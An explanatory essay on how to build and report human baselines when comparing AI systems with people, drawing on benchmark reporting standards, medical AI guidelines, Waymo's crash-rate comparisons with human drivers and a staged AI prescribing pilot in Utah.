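A claim about "human level" performance needs data from people, though a benchmark that only ranks models against one another does not. Wei and colleagues drew on AI evaluation research and measurement theory, which studies when a score can stand for an ability, to recommend how to design, carry out and report a human baseline. They also produced a checklist and applied it to the 115 baselines in their review. According to Romero and colleagues' summary of the review, common faults were small samples of whoever was easy to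 recruit, different test questions for people and models, and no indication of uncertainty.

### The mistakes that good practice prevents

A baseline needs a defined population because "expert" can cover people with very different knowledge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Developers would report the number of participants, their qualifications and fields, and how they were recruited. In an invented example, microbiologists average 71% on questions in their own speciality and 58% on questions outside it, so a score for "biologists" would depend on the mix of questions.

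A human baseline also needs a large enough sample of people. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests whether models' confidence in their answers matches their accuracy. Its human baseline comes from one volunteer, who answered 200 questions in a single long session, with exactly one minute for each.

Adding people helps only up to a point if there are few questions. Roughly, the standard error of a model's lead is

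√(*a*²/*P* + *b*²/*Q*),

where *P* is the number of people and *Q* the number of questions. The spread in people's skill is *a*, and *b* is how much the lead varies from one question to the next. The table uses invented values of 10 points for *a* and 40 for *b*.

| People | Questions | Standard error | Smallest lead that would be significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10.4 points | 20 points |
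| 25 | 5 | 18.0 points | 35 points |
| 25 | 200 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

The top row resembles *ConfidenceBench*, and the middle row resembles the medical comparisons that used five or six cases. McCaslin and colleagues, following Wei and colleagues, recommend calculating the necessary sample size before recruiting anyone.

People and models should also answer the same questions. Researchers sometimes save money by giving people a shortened test. Suppose a model gets 70% on a full test, and people get 75% on a quarter of its questions. People seem ahead, but the model might have scored 80% on those questions.

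A fair test gives people enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try. Developers may spend weeks finding the prompts that get the best performance from a model, and people also do worse without similar effort to help them perform well. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, experts have eight hours and can search the web but not use AI. They earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, and afterwards they report how hard they tried.

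In most comparisons, a human score that is too low makes the AI look better, which helps a company selling a diagnostic tool. In a test of dangerous abilities, it makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so a company that wants to release the model would prefer its human experts to do well. Readers should therefore consider whether the developer would benefit from a baseline that is too low or too high.

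Both scores also need a measure of uncertainty, because readers can't tell from the averages alone whether the difference is statistically significant. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text, a model averages 47.3% (95% confidence interval 42.1% to 52.5%) and experts average 62% (51.7% to 72.3%). If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the experts' lead runs from about 3 to 26 points. The lead is therefore statistically significant, though many readers would take the slight overlap between the two scores' intervals to mean that there is no clear difference.

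Researchers should release the data, preferably each person's result on each question. Others can then check the scoring or compare the system with a different group, as happened with GPT-4's bar exam percentile. Publishing the questions lets future models train on them, so an outside body can keep them private while the researchers publish the human results.

### Where the standards differ

STREAM covers how developers report a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a poor baseline. It also allows developers to leave out human baselines if they explain why. Testing people might be illegal, dangerous or too expensive, or it might be pointless because weaker models already score far above experts.

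In that case the developer must offer another way to interpret the score, such as comparing its model with a more capable one or asking a panel of experts to agree in advance which scores would be worrying. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models with other models can have a ratchet effect, in which each new model looks unremarkable beside the last while the absolute danger grows. The exemption for tasks on which models already beat experts has a similar weakness, because if the original human baseline was too low, nobody will measure it again.

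Developers' reports were incomplete when the standard appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three developers' reports from that spring with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but not consistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

Burnell and colleagues recommend comparing a system with a representative sample of educated adults and reporting the share it outperforms on each of ten mental abilities. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each ability. To identify a system that could match almost anyone in the sample, they suggest using the 99th percentile instead of the top score, because it is hard to put a margin of error on a maximum. They also say these tests are no substitute for testing a system on the job it will do.

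Their proposal handles tools differently from STREAM. They want people and systems to have the same external tools, but would test each system with its built-in tools as well. They acknowledge that this is like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The problem mostly disappears for a hospital or court, which should test both people and systems with the tools they would have at work.

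Romero and colleagues would instead use their world-population scale. If *p* is the share of people who could do a task, its difficulty is

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*),

so with *B* set to 10, a task that 1% of people could do is at level 2, and one that 0.1% could do is at level 3. An ordinary human baseline loses much of its use when a harder benchmark replaces the old one, whereas a common scale would carry over. To check the language models' estimates, the researchers had them predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best method had low errors. But this tests the method only on people who took the tests.

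Medical guidelines focus more on systems in use. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, researchers should state which version of the software they tested, what skills its users needed, how people and software worked together, and what errors occurred. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers small early studies in working clinics. In its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends having several clinicians read the same cases with and without the software. Their performance without it is the human baseline, which suits a product meant to assist them.

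### The average person, the typical professional or the best expert

Each comparison group suits a different question. The average person is the right baseline for asking whether an ability is common among people. The professionals who do the work now are the right baseline for deciding whether to use a system, as in the hospital's X-ray example. The best expert is relevant to whether AI can do something no person can, or whether a patient with access to a leading specialist would be worse off switching to AI.

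Readers can easily confuse outperforming the average specialist with outperforming the best ones. Romero and colleagues report that specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of postgraduate science questions, and that leading models were scoring 85% to 88%. Those models outperformed the average specialist, but the average doesn't show how the best specialists would do.

The best human score also depends on how many people take the test. Suppose specialists average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of five would score about 72% on average, and the best of 50 about 82%. A system that scores 75% would therefore beat the best human in a small study and lose to the best in a larger one, even if the specialists in both were equally skilled on average. Comparing the system with a percentile of human scores instead of the best score avoids most of this problem.

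### The 94% of crashes blamed on drivers

Driverless cars illustrate these choices because researchers have compared the same cars with several human baselines. Their supporters have often started with a bad one, the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes.

The 94% figure comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page fact sheet from the US road safety agency. Investigators studied 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and assigned the "critical reason" to a driver in 94% of them. As Streetsblog points out, the agency said that the critical reason is often just the last failure in a chain of events and is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". If a driver brakes too late at a badly lit junction, investigators would assign the critical reason to the driver, even though a street lamp might have prevented the crash.

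Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the federal board that investigates transport accidents, called the figure misleading in January 2022 and said the Transportation Department should stop using it (TTNews, *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*). She explained that the board's investigators also look at the vehicle, the road and the regulators (Streetsblog, *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’*, 2022).

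Comparing software with human drivers requires the number of crashes per mile for each. The 94% figure is a share of crashes, so even if it described their causes correctly, it would not be a human baseline. It could be the same for drivers who crash once in a million miles and drivers who crash a hundred times in that distance. Replacing the driver would not prevent 94% of crashes either, because software makes its own mistakes and other people can still drive into the car.

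### Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers

Early comparisons per mile were hardly more reliable. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), a 2018 study by Banerjee and colleagues used 42 crashes in California to conclude that driverless cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse than people. The state required companies to report any damage, while people often don't report even serious crashes, so the baseline made people look far safer than they were.

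A human baseline can also mislead when it uses a different unit from the AI figure. In 2022 US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, points out that a company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. Comparing that count with the human rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles would make a fleet that was as safe as human drivers look over 70% worse.

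A checklist called RAVE now sets out how to avoid such errors when comparing the crash rates of automated vehicles and human drivers. Researchers from Waymo and the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) helped write it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that dividing crashes by miles isn't enough, because the miles being compared must also match in location, road type and driving conditions.

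In the IIHS's own study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. They left out motorways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them. To deal with the difference in reporting, they read the companies' description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, counting doubtful cases as reportable.

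Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's rate is 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The human rate weights each city by how much people drive there. Weighting by Waymo's mileage instead gives an expected 192 crashes for human drivers over the same distance, which still puts Waymo 67% lower.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271 million miles. It corrects for unreported crashes in the opposite way, by raising the human count. If police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, the true number is the police count divided by 0.68. Waymo also adjusts for driving more in dense districts, where people crash more often. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. That means about 3 serious crashes, when human drivers would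 have had 58.

The 32% is uncertain. In telephone surveys sponsored by NHTSA, an estimated 47% of all crashes went unreported in 1981 and about 30% in 2010. But without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's 82% only falls to 74%, and the serious-injury figure does not use that correction.

The adjustment for location can matter much more, as San Francisco shows.

| Crashes with injuries in San Francisco, per million miles | Waymo | People | Waymo lower by |
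|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, whole urban area, police reports | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| Waymo, adjusted for location and unreported crashes | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Waymo's own rate against Teoh and colleagues' human rate | 0.67 | 1.27 | 47% |

Waymo's human baseline is more than five times as high as the IIHS one. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from location, since the IIHS area includes Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. The bottom row is deliberately unfair to Waymo, because it compares every injury the company reported with only the police-reported injuries for human drivers, who were also driving in a wider and easier area. Waymo is still well ahead there, and the same calculation puts its rate 50% lower in Los Angeles, 58% lower in Phoenix and 63% lower in Austin.

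### Objections to the driverless comparisons

Teoh and colleagues had to rely on the companies' own descriptions. In 16% of the incidents that the researchers judged too minor to report, the records mention the police. If that share holds for Waymo's driverless cars and all those crashes should have counted, the 68% falls to about 44%. However, Teoh and colleagues think their method put Waymo at a disadvantage, because many of the crashes they did count had no sign of police involvement.

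Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, gives another reason for caution about these descriptions. Jang had a language model read them and compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. The model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. Jang thinks the model picked up the companies' framing. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions themselves, but they worked from the same text.

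Many driverless cars are empty when they crash, so fewer people can get hurt. Jang looked at crashes above a set level of severity, from all companies, and found that someone was injured in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. These figures measure the severity of crashes, not their number. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Its crashes in which any airbag went off are also 82% below the human baseline, and that measure doesn't depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo.

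Another objection is that average drivers are too easy to beat because they include drunk and distracted people. Teoh and colleagues agree that comparing a system with how people drive differs from comparing it with how well they could drive, and they consider both comparisons legitimate. The average driver is a reasonable starting point for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis. GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complains in its statement *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' record.

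A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an Uber needs a different baseline, ride-hail drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that these drivers are younger, more often male and on the road for longer hours than other drivers, which raises their risk. Waymo says no public data would allow a full comparison with them, or with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. On Waymo's figures, careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average to match its cars. An insurance study that Waymo took part in used a harder baseline, drivers of recent car models, and found that Waymo's advantage in injury claims fell only from 92% to 90%.

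None of this shows whether the cars prevent deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would average only about 1.1 in 50 million miles and would have a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately. Its results also can't be extended to snow, motorways or other companies, most of which don't publish their mileage.

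### How much evidence each use needs

A human baseline needs stronger evidence when more depends on the claim it supports. Similarly, under the consolidation test for legal reform, a finding has to meet a higher standard before lawmakers act on it.

| Use of the comparison | Human evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Prompting research | A rough baseline, with its size and conditions stated |
| Claiming superiority | The same questions for a defined group, with uncertainty on both sides |
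| Advising a professional | A trial of professionals with and without the system, in their normal work |
| Replacing a professional | A comparison with the present service on real cases, including rare harms, and monitoring afterwards |

A single volunteer is enough to suggest that a task is worth studying. Evidence that suits one use can be irrelevant to another. For example, a test of AI working alone doesn't measure how well it would advise a hospital's doctors. Waymo's evidence, except on deaths, is good enough for the bottom row on ordinary streets in the cities where it has driven most.

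But a company can't get that kind of evidence without replacing some drivers first, so companies usually start small. Waymo drove 70,000 miles in San Francisco without a human driver in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024. Early miles put few people at risk and show whether the next stage is reasonable.

In October 2026 Utah began a similar pilot, which lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

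If physicians find no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 clean cases, the limit is about 0.6%. That may be low enough for acne creams. If one serious mistake in a thousand would be too many for a drug, ruling out a higher rate would take about 3,000 clean cases.

Counting the AI's mistakes also doesn't show whether it prescribes better than physicians. To find out, Utah would need physicians to treat similar patients, and reviewers to judge both sets of prescriptions without knowing which came from the AI. The physicians who approve prescriptions could also record their own choice before seeing the AI's, at least for some patients. Otherwise they may accept a doubtful suggestion that they would not have made themselves.

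### Cost, scarce experts and changing models

A good human baseline often costs less than people assume. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, fifteen experts working eight hours each at $200 an hour would cost $24,000 before bonuses. A leading AI company can easily afford that, but a university team may not be able to. The team can instead give each expert a random share of the questions, or share the cost of a common baseline with other teams. It can also make a narrower claim, such as "better than four radiologists at one hospital", at no extra cost.

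If only a few dozen people in the world understand a subject, researchers can't recruit a large sample on any budget. They can still publish each expert's score separately to show how much the scores differ. For some safety decisions, a panel that agrees in advance on which scores would be worrying can replace a human baseline. But the panel's judgment is an opinion about what a score means, so it can't support a claim that a model beats people.

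If researchers keep the questions private and store the human answers, they can compare next year's model with the same people in an afternoon. The most common objection, that models change faster than studies finish, is therefore less of a problem for human baselines than for trials of a system in use. The baseline ages if the profession changes, for example because doctors get used to working with AI, so researchers should renew it from time to time.

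An update to a system already in use needs its own check. Waymo pools crashes from all its software versions to get enough miles for a good estimate of its overall record, but this could hide a bad recent update. A developer can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and have people examine the cases where the versions disagree. If they disagree on many cases, a regulator could return the new version to an earlier stage. In Utah, that would mean a substantially changed model again needs a physician's approval for its first 100 patients.
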